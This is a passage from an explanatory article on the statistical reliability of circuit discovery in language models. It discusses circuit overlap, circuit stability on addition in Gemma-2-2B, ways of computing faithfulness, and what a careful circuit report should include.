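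In this example, two circuits are either identical or have an index of 1/3. A distribution with separate peaks is a warning sign. Méloux and colleagues saw something like this for GPT-2 small. Separate peaks could also mean that the model has several valid circuits for the same prompts, as in the tiny networks described earlier.

A researcher can investigate by drawing several samples from each template separately. If circuits from the same template overlap well but those from different templates don't, the model probably handles the templates differently. If circuits from the same template also overlap poorly, she can try larger samples, which should increase the overlap if the problem is random error. She can also run a permutation test, which shuffles the template labels between prompts to estimate how large a gap between same-template and different-template overlap would arise by chance.

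Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, treats differences between prompts as information about the model. Sun gives each type of prompt a "soft circuit", which lists the effect of ablating each edge separately, without a cutoff. Sun compares two soft circuits by their rank correlation, which is 1 if the edges are in the same order in both. A model is stable on a task if, for every way of dividing the task into subtasks that the researcher considers, the average correlation between subtasks is high.

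Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B, a model with more than 79,000 edges. Each of the 64 subtasks fixed the lengths of the two numbers, from one to eight digits each. At a required correlation of 0.6, the subtasks fell into about five families, such as problems in which both numbers have the same length. At 0.4 they formed a single family, so all the subtasks seem to rely on some common components.

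Addition problems with a longer first number were in a different family from those with a longer second number. The model was also generally more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Sun argues that the model hasn't fully learned that a + b equals b + a.

The differences in accuracy make this more convincing than differences between circuits would alone. But swapping the numbers also moves digits to different positions, which could change the edge scores even if the model used the same method. We also need to know how well two samples of the same subtask agree before interpreting a correlation of 0.6 between different subtasks. Sun reports similar links between stability and generalisation on Boolean expressions and sports questions, and finds that asking a model to reason step by step can make its circuits more stable.

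### One circuit, uneven scores

As we saw earlier, a circuit's faithfulness on a single prompt can be extreme if corrupting that prompt has little effect on the model. Wu and colleagues therefore think that uneven scores between prompts are mostly harmless. Suppose the effect of the original prompt compared with its corrupted version is:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Absolute error | Relative error |
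|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 400% |

The circuit is closer to the model on the second prompt, but its relative error is 40 times as large as on the first. The average relative error is 205%. If we add up the effects before dividing, the circuit's total is 0.77 and the model's is 0.81, an error of 5%. Wu and colleagues recommend this second calculation, and Wang and colleagues used it to get 87% for the IOI circuit. With this method, an effect that is too large on one prompt can cancel one that is too small on another, so a report should also include the typical absolute error on individual prompts.

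Dividing by a small number is only part of the explanation. The effect is also spread over more edges on prompts where the behaviour is weak, so a circuit of the same size captures a smaller share of it than on prompts where the behaviour is strong.

### What a careful report includes

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report how circuits vary under the bootstrap, and that they justify their choice of settings. The following details would let a reader judge whether a circuit is likely to hold up:

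- The number of prompts and the number of templates. Ten thousand sentences from 15 templates contain little information about a sixteenth. To estimate how much new wording would matter, the bootstrap should redraw whole templates instead of individual sentences.
- The form of ablation, the metric and the rule for choosing edges, with results for at least one reasonable alternative to each.
- The average overlap between repeated searches and how widely it varies, along with the sizes of the circuits and the overlap with circuits for other tasks.
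- A confidence interval for each important score, and for faithfulness on prompts that the search didn't use. Méloux and colleagues tested their circuits on the same prompts they used to find them, as is common in the field.
- The inclusion frequency of each component, meaning the fraction of repeated searches that select it.

Inclusion frequencies show which parts of a circuit are reliable. Méloux and colleagues calculated them for 330 circuits for comparing years in GPT-2 small, found with many different samples and settings. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of the circuits, and about half of those appeared in at least 10% of them. The edge from MLP layer 10 to the output was the most common, at 92%. They report that seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, but their list of frequencies has only four above 80% and seven above 70%.

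The frequencies are estimates. If an edge appears in 80 of 100 bootstrap searches, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. A high frequency doesn't prove that an edge matters, since a biased method can make the same mistake every time. An edge can also matter despite having a low frequency. In the network that uses A on half of its prompts and B on the other half, C has a frequency of 100%, while A and B have about 50% each. A researcher who kept only the components above 80% would keep only C, which can't produce the behaviour by itself on any prompt.
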